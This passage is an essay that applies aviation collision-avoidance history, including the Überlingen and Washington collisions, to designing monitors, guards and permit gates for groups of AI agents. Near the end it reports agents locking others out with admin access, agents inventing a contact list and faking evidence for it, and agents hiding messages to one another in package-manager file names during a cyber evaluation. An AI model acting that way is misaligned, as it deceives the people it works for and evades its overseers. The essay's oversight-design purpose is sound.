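Aviation faced the same choice for its last-resort system for avoiding collisions. In the 1970s, the FAA worked on both airborne systems and a ground-based one, later called ATARS. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, ATARS would track aircraft from the ground, calculate how to avoid a collision and transmit instructions to the cockpit. Engineers flight-tested an early version between 1974 and 1977. Where one ground computer chose the instructions for both aircraft,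 the aircraft would not have needed a protocol to agree on opposite directions.

In June 1981 the head of the FAA, J. Lynn Helms, announced that the agency would concentrate on an airborne system, TCAS. According to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (OTA, 1989), the system had to fit with existing air traffic control, work in dense traffic, suit different kinds of aircraft and require no ground equipment. The last requirement excluded ATARS.

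Cost and independence were probably the main reasons for it. OTA's 1982 report, *Airport and Air Traffic Control System*, notes that the government has to pay for ground-based collision avoidance but not for airborne equipment. It also notes that some centers' computers were already running at full capacity, and that critics saw the computers' frequent interruptions as a threat to safety. A backup that relied on ground radar could have failed along with the system it was backing up.

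Moving the check into the aircraft created a different load problem. If each of n aircraft queries every other one, a full round takes n(n − 1) exchanges, which is 90 for ten aircraft and 9,900 for a hundred. A single ground radar would need ten or a hundred. TCAS's predecessor, BCAS, caused too much radio interference in crowded airspace when it operated without ground support, and fixing this required expensive ground equipment. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS limits the load partly by querying less threatening aircraft only once every five seconds.

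The FAA continued to develop central checks for the earlier stages of a conflict. One plan, AERA, called for computers to issue conflict-free routes and might have doubled the number of aircraft each controller could handle. OTA warned that controllers would struggle to take over by hand if the computers failed and had no automated backup. A company that uses a central monitor to supervise a thousand AI agents could face the same problem, because its staff couldn't review all the agents' requests while the monitor was down.

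### The collision near Washington

The collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025 shows how a central check can fail while it is still running. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. According to the safety board's analysis in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, he had felt "a little overwhelmed" earlier that evening with ten aircraft. About 90 seconds before the collision he was responsible for 12, and he and the pilots exchanged 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes.

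The controller could see both aircraft on radar, but the helicopter's pilots were responsible for keeping them apart. Normal rules would have required 1.5 miles of horizontal separation or 500 feet of vertical separation. Applying those rules to every helicopter would have meant holding many of them back and making some airliners repeat their approach, so controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear by eye. About two minutes before the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the airliner in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. The controller agreed, which turned a central check into a distributed one. The instructor was probably looking at the wrong airplane, since several were approaching in the dark and looked like points of light.

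The remaining safeguards did not make up for this:

- A conflict alert sounded in the tower, but the same kind of alert is audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance.
- The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but someone on board pressed a microphone button at that moment and blocked the instruction.
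- Helicopters and airplanes used different radio frequencies, so neither crew could hear what the other said.
- The airliner's TCAS warned of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It gave no resolution advisory because it suppresses them below 900 feet during a descent, partly to avoid unnecessary alerts near airports.

The airspace also left little room for error. Helicopters on this route had to stay at or below 200 feet, and airliners landing on runway 33 followed a three-degree descent path. The NTSB calculated in *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) that a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern riverbank would have only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airliner on that path, and less if it flew farther out over the river. That is under the 100-foot vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision, so two aircraft could have a near mid-air collision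 even if each followed its own rules.

Measurement errors could also use up the 75 feet. The permitted errors in a helicopter's altimeter can add up to more than 100 feet, and this crew probably saw an altitude about 100 feet too low. They collided with the airliner at about 278 feet, most likely believing they were under the limit. Of the 523 helicopter flights the safety board examined on that part of the route, 260 had exceeded the limit at some point. The FAA had not designed the routes to keep helicopters apart from airliners, though some Army pilots believed the altitude limits did so.

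The collision was only partly a joint failure, because the helicopter was too high and its crew had not identified the airliner. Still, NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the placement of the route and too much reliance on pilots to avoid other aircraft by sight as part of the probable cause. The board had urged the FAA to close that stretch of the route whenever runway 33 was in use for landings or the opposite runway for departures. The FAA went further and removed the stretch from its charts in March 2025. Closing it only at certain times would have required someone to coordinate helicopter flights with runway use. Removing it avoids the need for that communication but also rules out many flights that would have been safe. Fixed quotas likewise rule out safe actions.

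A second controller could have reduced the load by handling the five helicopters while the first handled the seven airplanes. The safety board concluded that the helicopter might then have received a better and earlier warning. Some controllers preferred the combined position, though, because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. An operator who splits an overloaded AI monitor into several copies will likewise need a way to catch conflicts between agents that report to different copies.

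Even a slow central check could also have found the problem years earlier. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The safety board faulted the FAA for failing to review the available data, and recommended an agreed definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters. Operators of AI agents can review their logs in the same way, even where checking every action in advance would be too slow.

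### A shared registry for drone flights

Drone operators have an arrangement that is partly central and partly distributed. It follows ASTM F3548, an industry standard from 2021, and works like this:

1. Before a flight, an operator's software asks a shared registry which other operators have plans for the same area and time.
2. It gets the details of those plans directly from the other operators and finds a route that doesn't conflict with them.
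3. It registers its own plan and includes the version number of every plan it has taken into account.
4. If another operator has added or changed a plan in the meantime, a version number will be missing or out of date. The registry then refuses the new plan, and the operator has to look again.

The registry ensures that each operator has seen all the current plans before registering a route, which prevents two operators from claiming the same empty airspace at the same moment. The operators check their own routes for conflicts and must trust one another to do so honestly. If the registry fails, nobody can register new flights, but the drones already in the air still have compatible plans. Delivery companies began sharing airspace near Dallas in this way in 2024.

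AI coding agents could use the same method for a shared design document. An agent would submit a change along with the version numbers of the sections it had relied on. A simple program, which wouldn't need to understand the document, would reject the change if any of those versions were out of date.

A registry is particularly useful when the agents belong to different companies and no single overseer has authority over all of them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the report by Reid and colleagues, warns that agents interacting across organizations create risks that no single organization can fully see or control. Gradient Institute, which produced the report, says that as agents interact more widely, the necessary controls shift from what each company can do alone toward shared frameworks and public infrastructure. The companies still have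 to agree on who will pay for the registry and run it.

### Harmless answers that reveal a secret

With AI agents, what the checker can see may matter more than how quickly it responds. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied agents that each hold part of a company's data. One might hold the names that match customer numbers, another each customer's purchases, and a third insurance claims. Someone who asks all three could combine individually harmless answers to learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and may be worried about his heart.

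The experiment used 119 scenarios, which included both harmful and harmless combinations. The attacking agent, always the model Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for what to ask, so the experiment measured how well the defenders could stop a well-prepared attacker. Each defending agent could answer a question or refuse. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of sensitive cases in which the attacker learned nothing, and the second is the percentage of harmless cases in which the questioner got the right answer.

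| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| List of sensitive combinations and own past questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| Same, plus an estimate of what the attacker knows | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| One agent votes several times, and any "no" blocks | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
| Agents share their histories and vote, and any "no" blocks | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

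Only the agents in the last row knew what the questioner had asked the others. For every model, some defense without this sharing blocked more leaks, but the agents that shared gave more correct answers to harmless questions than those using the other two strict defenses (estimating what the attacker knows, and voting alone). An agent that can't see the other conversations has to be suspicious of any question that might complete a secret. Similarly, a purchasing agent with a fixed quota has to stop at $6,000 even when the others have spent almost nothing.

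The advantage was largest with Qwen and almost disappeared with GPT-5, which did about as well with only a list of sensitive combinations and its own history. With 119 scenarios, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The shared defense also had several agents with different data voting, so sharing may not explain all of the advantage. Patil and colleagues call the shared defense the most balanced overall, but it ranked first on their combined score only with Gemini.

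Sharing histories also creates a risk. The agents pass one another their past answers as well as the questions, so every voting agent would receive the information that could be combined to violate John's privacy. A single central checker would keep that information in one place, but an attacker who gained access to it would get everything. A safer design might record only which kinds of data each questioner has received, without the contents. In the example, it would be enough to know that a questioner already had the names and the purchases.

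### Monitors that remember earlier actions

A monitor may need a record of earlier actions even when it oversees only one agent. If an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company, each step can look acceptable although the result is a leak. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor for such cases. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It then uses these to look up the probability, estimated from earlier runs of the same type of task, that the agent will commit a violation within the next few steps.

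On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. Showing that model the three most recent actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

These results are weaker evidence that remembering past actions helps than they appear, because the type of task almost determined the outcome. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in every communication task and in 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3% to 4% of the others. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without looking at any actions, would have done about as well as the monitor, catching 97% of the violations and raising false alarms on 12% of the safe runs. The labels also came mostly from the rules that the monitor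 used to track the agent. Those rules did not depend on what an email said, so an agent that sent a properly anonymized summary could count as having leaked data.

Extending such a monitor to a group takes more than combining the agents' records. If one agent reads a confidential file and another sends an email, a monitor that follows each agent separately may find nothing wrong. A monitor that applied the same rules to their pooled records could flag the two actions even if the agents had never communicated. To distinguish a leak from a coincidence, it would have to track what information each agent passed to the others.

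## When two overseers give conflicting instructions

Many groups of agents have both a central and a distributed check, as aircraft do with controllers and TCAS. An AI agent may take orders from an *orchestrator*, a program that assigns work to several agents, while its own guard checks each action. Having both creates a new joint property, because the overseers' instructions must be compatible. In 2002, either a controller's instructions or those from TCAS would have kept two aircraft apart, but one crew followed the controller, the other followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided.

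### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board was flying west over southern Germany on its way from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying north from Italy to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minutes in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

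| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew first calls Zurich. The Boeing reached the same altitude 21 seconds earlier, and the aircraft are about 64 nautical miles apart. |
| 21:33:18 | The Tupolev's crew notices the Boeing on the TCAS display, 27 nautical miles away. |
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert goes off at the control center in Karlsruhe, Germany. Controllers there try eleven times to phone Zurich and can't get through. |
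| 21:34:42 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory. |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 21:34:56 | As he finishes, TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down. |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is advising a climb. The captain answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
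| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and this time the crew acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. |

The controller needed to act by 21:33:49 to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but he acted a minute later. He was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens with separate radio frequencies, and a faulty phone system kept him from reaching an airport about a late arrival. Maintenance work had also disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

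The Karlsruhe controllers saw the danger, but their rules required them to coordinate with Zurich before acting outside their own area. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency. The BFU thought they were right not to, because a broadcast would have confused everyone and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

### Two safe plans that did not mix

The controller intended the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. When they collided, the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its cruising altitude, so this plan would have worked even though he gave the instruction late. TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. With the standard pilot response, each aircraft could have moved about 740 feet in the 36 seconds available, so this plan would have worked too. But the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed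 TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The two plans fail the swap test because combining the Tupolev's part of the first with the Boeing's part of the second produces a collision.

Everyone involved lacked some of the information needed to see this:

- The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advisories. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. By then he had turned to the late arrival on his other screen.
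- The Tupolev's crew knew that the two instructions conflicted, but not that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend. The BFU suggests that the captain may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advice.
- The Boeing's crew was on the same radio frequency and could have heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. Russia later argued that this gave the crew a chance to avoid the collision. The BFU found that the crew had reacted correctly.
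- The two TCAS units had agreed on opposite senses but had no way to learn what the controller had ordered.

### Rules that pointed both ways

The Tupolev's captain had a few seconds to choose, and the rules were unclear about which instruction to follow. The aircraft's operations manual described air traffic control as the main way to avoid collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited any maneuver opposite to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller's instructions come first.

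International rules did not settle the question either. ICAO's procedures for pilots described advisories as assistance and left pilots free to use their own judgment. ICAO warned against maneuvering opposite to an advisory, but in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Under one piece of European guidance, pilots were to follow an advisory over a conflicting instruction from a controller, but the guidance was not legally binding on either airline.

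Controllers had a clearer rule. Once a pilot reported following an advisory, the controller was not to change that aircraft's path. This rule could work only if the controller received the report in time.

The Tupolev's crew had little experience with TCAS. Russia did not require it on domestic flights, and none of the crew had practiced responding to it in a simulator. The copilot questioned the descent twice, but he had no official role on that flight, and the captain had already decided. The BFU listed the crew's descent against the TCAS advisory as an immediate cause of the accident, and the incomplete and partly contradictory rules as an underlying cause.

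### Why TCAS did not reverse its advice

A similar conflict had occurred 17 months earlier, in January 2001. The captain of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was advising a climb, and the aircraft nearly hit one of the airline's DC-10s, which was also descending.

In both cases, TCAS might have prevented the danger by reversing both advisories, so that the crew obeying TCAS climbed instead. The Überlingen aircraft carried version 7.0, which could reverse advisories, but two features of its design kept it from doing so.

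The 100-foot limit prevented a reversal because the Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost level with each other. The designers had included the limit to avoid frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less.

The other was an assumption that pilots obey. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) explains that each unit decided whether to keep an advisory by assuming its own pilot would follow it. If a climb would still work once the crew started climbing, the unit kept advising a climb. The BFU recorded both transponder addresses, and the Tupolev's was lower, so only its unit could start a reversal. The Tupolev's crew was disobeying that unit, but it still calculated as if they would obey, and eight seconds before the collision it advised them to climb faster.

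### From the first warning to version 7.1

Analysts had identified the problem, which they labeled SA01, before either event; EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) dates the discovery to 2000. By 2006, Zeitlin and colleagues knew of 12 cases, including three in the United States and one in Japan. Everyone who set up a program to look for cases found some.

European analysts proposed a remedy, CP112E, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory dates to 2004. It makes two changes:

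- Each unit monitors its own aircraft's vertical speed. If the crew is not following the advisory, the unit stops assuming that it will and projects the movement it actually observes.
- The rule about minimum vertical distance is less strict, so TCAS can reverse its advice even when the aircraft are almost level with each other.

With these changes, the Tupolev's unit could have detected the descent, switched its own advice to "descend" and sent the Boeing's unit a message ruling out a descent. The Boeing's crew would then have received an instruction to climb.

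To judge whether the change was worth making, Zeitlin and colleagues estimated how often the flaw would cause a collision between two aircraft with TCAS. One European airline had encountered the flaw twice in about 423,000 flight hours, or 4.7 times per million hours. They put the chance that such an event would end in a collision at 0.46%. With about 12.5 million flight hours a year in European airspace, that would mean about 59 events a year and one collision every four years. This rate was higher than regulators accept for a catastrophic failure.

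Two events are very little evidence, so the researchers' 95% range for the frequency is wide, from 0.57 to 17 events per million flight hours. By the same calculation, that is between one collision every 30 years and about one a year.

They estimated that CP112E would cut the risk to between 30% and 50% of its previous level, or one collision every seven to twelve years. The improvement is smaller near the ground. In one set of simulations, the change nearly halved the number of near mid-air collisions overall but prevented only 24% in the lowest altitude band. Advisories there come only 15 to 20 seconds before closest approach, which leaves little time to detect that a pilot is disobeying.

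If every pilot followed every advisory, the change would cause slightly more near mid-air collisions than it prevented, though both numbers would be tiny. It becomes worthwhile once more than about 1% of pilots don't comply, and actual noncompliance was much higher. In radar recordings from around Boston, most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly, and a fairly large share moved in the wrong direction.

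In 2008, the American standards body RTCA published version 7.1, which includes the change. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, lists the old flaw as a contributing factor in both the Japanese and German accidents. European rules required the new version on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015, about 15 years after analysts first identified the problem.

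ACAS Xa does better still. Lee and colleagues report that in 100,000 simulated encounters, all with the SA01 geometry, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 4.1% with version 7.1 and 1.9% with ACAS Xa.

### Putting the advisory first

Software can limit the damage when a pilot disobeys, but it is better if pilots know which instruction to follow. Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS, whether a controller's contrary instruction comes before, during or after the advisory. International rules now require pilots to follow the advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never maneuver in the opposite direction. After a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path, and is not responsible for keeping it apart from others, until the conflict is over.

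Crews have good reasons to follow TCAS over the controller in the final seconds. TCAS recalculates every second and has already coordinated with the other aircraft, whereas the controller in Zurich needed almost eight seconds to speak his first instruction. The BFU argued that a crew at that stage has no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

Giving the controller priority over TCAS could also have prevented the collision if both crews had followed his plan. But he had given the Boeing no instruction during the emergency, so its crew would have had to ignore TCAS and trust that he was dealing with the problem. If he had overlooked it, neither crew would have acted.

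TCAS takes priority over the controller only for vertical movement and only while the advisory lasts. A pilot can often continue a turn the controller has asked for, and should return to the assigned altitude once TCAS announces that the conflict is over.

Pilots may still disobey the rule. Over Fribourg, Switzerland, in 2011, TCAS advised an Airbus to descend and a business jet to climb, and both crews complied. Nine seconds later, a controller told the business jet to descend, and its crew did so. The aircraft passed about 100 feet apart. TCAS reversed both advisories shortly afterward, once the business jet was below the Airbus.

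### Whether controllers should see the advisories

Controllers normally learn of an advisory when the pilot reports it by radio. Over Überlingen, the Boeing's report came 23 seconds after the advisory. At first the captain was alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, and then the frequency was busy. When it cleared, both pilots began speaking at once, and the rest of their message coincided with a call on the controller's other frequency.

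TCAS equipment already had a function for sending advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated it. In 2004 the BFU recommended that ICAO develop the function. Some countries have since introduced it, though ICAO has no rules on how controllers should use the information.

It is unclear how much this would have helped over Überlingen. The controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after the advisories, and a fast display might have prevented that. But he had first given the instruction before there was any advisory to display, and the Tupolev's crew was already following that instruction.

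A display can also mislead controllers, because it shows what TCAS has advised and not what the pilot is doing. A controller who saw "climb" next to the Tupolev might have stopped worrying about it while it descended. The display also makes responsibility less clear, because the controller hands it over when the pilot reports an advisory. A controller who sees an advisory on the screen but hears nothing from the pilot has to either speak and risk contradicting an advisory the pilot is following, or stay silent and risk leaving a pilot who isn't following it without help.

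### An orchestrator and two guards

AI agents could fail in the same way. Suppose two agents each manage one of two backup servers. Both need a restart, but at least one must always stay on. The orchestrator tells agent A to restart its server and agent B to wait. The agents' guards, which exchange messages, decide that B should restart and A should wait. If A follows the orchestrator and B follows its guard, both servers go down.

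The operator should decide in advance which overseer has priority, and every agent has to apply the same rule. Giving priority to either the guards or the orchestrator would keep one server on. The guards are probably the better choice if they have newer information and coordinate with each other, as TCAS units do. If they can't communicate, the orchestrator may know more. Stopping halfway through some tasks, such as moving a database, can do more harm than finishing, so the overseer that says "stop" shouldn't win automatically. The operator should also keep the rule in one place. Otherwise an agent could find one priority in its instructions and another in its tools' documentation, much as the Tupolev's crew had a manual that supported both choices.

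Each overseer also needs to know what the other has ordered. When a guard overrides the orchestrator, it should tell the orchestrator directly, because the agent may report the override late or not at all. The report should include both the guard's order and what the agent is actually doing. The orchestrator should then give no further orders about that action until the guard reports that the conflict is over. The orchestrator can also easily copy its own orders to the guards, whereas TCAS could not receive the controller's instructions.

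Finally, the guards have to allow for an agent that disobeys. A software guard can often block an action, which TCAS can't do, but an agent may find a way around it. If A starts restarting its server against its guard's order, the guard should immediately tell B's guard to keep the other server on, rather than keep planning as if A will wait. The operator can test this by making a simulated agent ignore its guard. Tests in which both pilots always obeyed would not have exposed the TCAS flaw that mattered in the Überlingen collision.

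## Setting up oversight for a group of AI agents

Suppose a company runs its website on three servers, each with its own maintenance agent. The site needs two servers to handle its traffic, so an agent may shut down its server only if it sees the other two running. Testing any single agent would reveal no problem with this rule, because an agent working alone never leaves the site with fewer than two servers. The rule fails when the agents work at the same time, because two agents can each see the other servers running and then both shut down their own. An overseer fixing the rule would follow much the same steps that aviation engineers took.

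### Ninety orderings

Each agent checks the other two servers and then, if both are running, shuts down its own. No server restarts during the episode. The three agents take two steps each, and each agent's check must come before its second step, so the six steps can happen in 6! / (2 × 2 × 2) = 90 orders.

The outcome depends on how many agents check before the first server shuts down. Those agents all find every server running, so each shuts down its own. An agent that checks later finds a server off and leaves its own on.

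| Checks before the first shutdown | Count | Orderings | Servers left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 agents × 6 orders for the other agents' steps | 18 | 2 |
| Two | 6 orders for the two checks × 2 agents that could shut down first × 3 orders for the rest | 36 | 1 |
| Three | 6 orders for the checks × 6 for the shutdowns | 36 | 0 |

In 72 of the 90 orderings, the site loses too many servers even though every agent followed its rule. More agents make this worse. If only one of n servers may be off, the fraction of orderings that are safe is 1/(2n − 1), which is one in five for three agents and one in 19 for ten.

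These are shares of orderings, not probabilities. If each agent starts at a random moment within the same hour and takes ten seconds between its check and its shutdown, the chance of a failure is 1 − (1 − 10/3600)³, or about 0.8%. But if a security notice starts three copies of one model at the same moment and they work at the same speed, they take the whole site down every time. The overseer can use the count to identify which orderings to rule out, but can learn how often they happen only from the timing of real agents.

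### A permit that only one agent can hold

Before repairing the rule, the overseer has to say exactly what the rule should achieve. "At least two servers up" is ambiguous because a server can answer a network signal but fail to load any pages. The company might count a server as up if it returns a test page within two seconds.

The agents can guarantee that maintenance never starts while another server is down. They can't guarantee that two servers will always be up, because one may crash while another is off for maintenance. A company that wants two running even then needs a fourth server.

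The simplest fix is a single permit. An agent takes the permit, checks the other two servers, shuts down its own if both are up, and returns the permit. The three agents now have to take turns, which leaves only six possible orderings. In all six, the first agent shuts down its server and the other two leave theirs running. The permit also rules out 12 safe orderings in which two agents overlap, but this adds only a little waiting.

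An agent has to take the permit before it checks. If it checks, waits for the permit and then shuts down its server without checking again, the permit rules out none of the 90 orderings. The two versions look almost the same in a design document, so it helps to recount the possible orderings after every change.

### An agent that stops halfway

The next test is to crash an agent while it holds the permit. If it crashes before shutting down its server, the other agents wait forever for the permit, so the site stays up but nobody can maintain it. If it crashes just after shutting down its server, that server also stays off until someone restarts it.

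An obvious remedy is to let the permit expire after, say, 60 seconds. But the agent may only be slow:

1. Agent A takes the permit, finds all the servers running, and stalls while it waits for a reply from its model.
2. The permit expires.
3. Agent B takes a new permit, finds all the servers running, and shuts down its own.
4. Agent A gets its reply and shuts down its server too.

Since a permit could expire between any agent's check and its shutdown, all 90 orderings are possible again. The unsafe ones are now much less likely, so ordinary testing would probably miss them.

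To fix this, the company can number the permits and allow only a small program, the *gate*, to shut down servers. An agent sends the gate its request and permit number, and the gate refuses any permit except the newest. When the gate approves a request, it records the server as out of service in the same step, without waiting for the machine to stop. Agents use this record for their checks.

If every permit expires at the worst possible moment, an agent succeeds only when no other agent has taken a permit since its check. The last agent to check always holds the newest permit, so it succeeds unless another agent has already succeeded. The agents therefore turn off exactly one server in each of the 90 orderings.

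| Design | Possible orderings | Safe orderings |
|---|---|---|
| No permit | 90 | 18 |
| Permit taken after the check | 90 | 18 |
| Permit taken before the check | 6 | 6 |
| Same, but the permit can expire | 90 | 18 |
| Same, and a gate refuses old permits | 90 | 90 |

Counting the orderings soon becomes impractical, because ten agents have about 2.4 quadrillion. A short proof works for any number of agents if the gate also checks its own record before each approval. The record holds the number of servers out of service, which starts at zero. The gate approves a shutdown only when that number is zero, raises it to one in the same step, and lowers it only after the server passes the page test again. The number can therefore never reach two. This final check makes the permit unnecessary for safety, though the permit still keeps two agents from both moving customers off their servers in preparation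 for a shutdown.

Reid and colleagues recommend the same principle for permissions in general, that an agent should confirm its authority at the moment it acts. In their example, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal the company no longer allows.

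They also warn about agents that hand work to others. If a maintenance agent starts a helper to carry out the shutdown, stopping the maintenance agent may leave the helper running. A stop order has to reach every helper, and each helper should have a time limit in case the order gets lost.

### Where to keep the permit and who can overrule it

The permit record shouldn't be on just one of the three servers, because it would be unavailable whenever that server was off. The simplest place for it is a separate machine. Maintenance is rare, so requests won't overload it as a thousand purchasing agents might overload a central counter. If the machine fails, maintenance stops but the site stays up.

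Alternatively, each server could keep a copy of the record, and an agent would need approval from two servers. Any two pairs of servers have at least one server in common, so two agents can't both get approval as long as each server approves only one agent at a time. This works while at least two servers are running. If only one is left, no agent can get a permit, which is the right result. This design is harder to build, and a company that can tolerate a delay in maintenance has little reason to build it.

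When the gate, the permit or the record is unavailable, the fallback is to leave the server running. This isn't safe in every emergency. If an intruder has taken over a server, it may have to be shut down immediately, even though another is already down. A named person should be able to order the shutdown, and the gate should record it so that the agents don't shut down the last one running.

In all other cases, the gate should take priority over the agents and any orchestrator that assigns their work. An agent with administrator access could still get around it, and in Anthropic's backend experiment some agents used that access to lock others out. The company should therefore remove shutdown rights from the agents' accounts rather than rely on telling the agents not to use them.

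### What carries over from aviation

The server repair uses several aviation practices. The overseer defined the failure so that two people would agree on it, kept messages short, repeated the analysis after each change, and tested an agent that didn't behave as planned. Like the in-flight check that Jeannin and colleagues discussed, the gate works no matter which model proposes the action. However, much of the evidence from aviation depends on conditions that don't hold for AI agents.

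A group of agents is easier to check when each agent has a short list of possible actions. The proof for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, covered 16 advisories, so two aircraft could receive only 256 combinations. An agent that can run any command has no such list. Reid and colleagues report that risk assessors often refuse to approve agents whose activities nobody can list in advance, which keeps many projects from getting past the experimental stage. Companies usually respond by narrowing what the agent can do. Reid and colleagues also suggest approving each plan instead of the agent, or extending trust gradually, as with an apprentice, though they point out that an agent, unlike an apprentice, can't be held to account.

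Aviation software also changes slowly, which delayed the fix for the Überlingen flaw but kept TCAS test results valid for years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3. By the end of the month, OpenAI had extended the card to two more models and to "dots", a new kind of always-on agent. If a company spent two months testing a group of agents, it could have stopped using that group by the time the tests ended.

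Overseers of AI agents also lack anything like the radar recordings used to build aviation's encounter models. Public databases mostly contain failures dramatic enough to make the news. According to Reid and colleagues, companies rarely share the subtler failures they find internally. Without such records, an overseer can simulate many situations but can't say how common each one is.

Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a second agent less useful as a check on the first. If two reviewers each miss one bad change in ten, both will miss the same change one time in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but possibly nearly one time in ten if they tend to miss the same things. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Buying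 from different suppliers may not help much, because nearly all of the 30 products in the *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of widely used agents, run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

The gate can break ties between identical agents by approving only one of three identical requests, much as unique addresses break ties between aircraft. Neither method helps if all the agents share a false belief, for example that a damaged server is healthy.

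Finally, "do not climb" means the same thing in every cockpit, but agents can interpret the same message differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, two companies' agents exchange an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. Both agents use the agreed form correctly, but the buyer expects 18 bags on March 7 and the supplier plans to send 18 crates on July 3.

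The owners may also want different things. Unlike a pilot in a near collision, a company whose pricing agent colludes with its competitors profits from the failure, so an overseer can't count on the company to look for the problem or report it.

### Checking only what the agents share

Putting every action through a gate would be slow and mostly pointless. Suppose ten agents each take 500 actions a day. About 11 million pairs of actions by different agents could in principle conflict each day. If only 2% of each agent's actions affect something the agents share, such as a production server, a bank account or a customer database, that number falls to 4,500. An engineer can understand a few small gates around these shared resources and write a proof for each.

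A narrow check also gives reviewers fewer alarms to review. Reviewers who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions may eventually approve everything. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how much each reviewer handles, and slowing or pausing the agents when the queue exceeds that limit.

The objection is that this protects only the properties someone has thought of. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment, were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. All four searched for the list over four days, each spending more than eight hours, while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A gate around the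 servers or the budget would not have caught this, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing a rule against it in advance.

Anderson describes a more serious case, in which agents used a channel that nobody had planned for. While attacking the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in the names of files in a package manager, a system for distributing software. OpenAI cleared this message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. An overseer who had listed the agents' shared resources would probably have included the package manager as a source of software but missed that the agents could use it to communicate.

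The objection is right about what gates can do, but checking every pair of actions wouldn't solve the problem either, because a checker also needs to know what to look for. It is better to combine a few strict gates with broader and cheaper measures:

- *Limits on totals.* A circuit breaker pauses the agents when their combined use of something passes a threshold. It would have stopped the flooded job queue in Anthropic's experiment without anyone predicting programs that ask 30 times a second.
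- *Few permissions.* An agent that can't reach a system can't misuse it in a way nobody expected.
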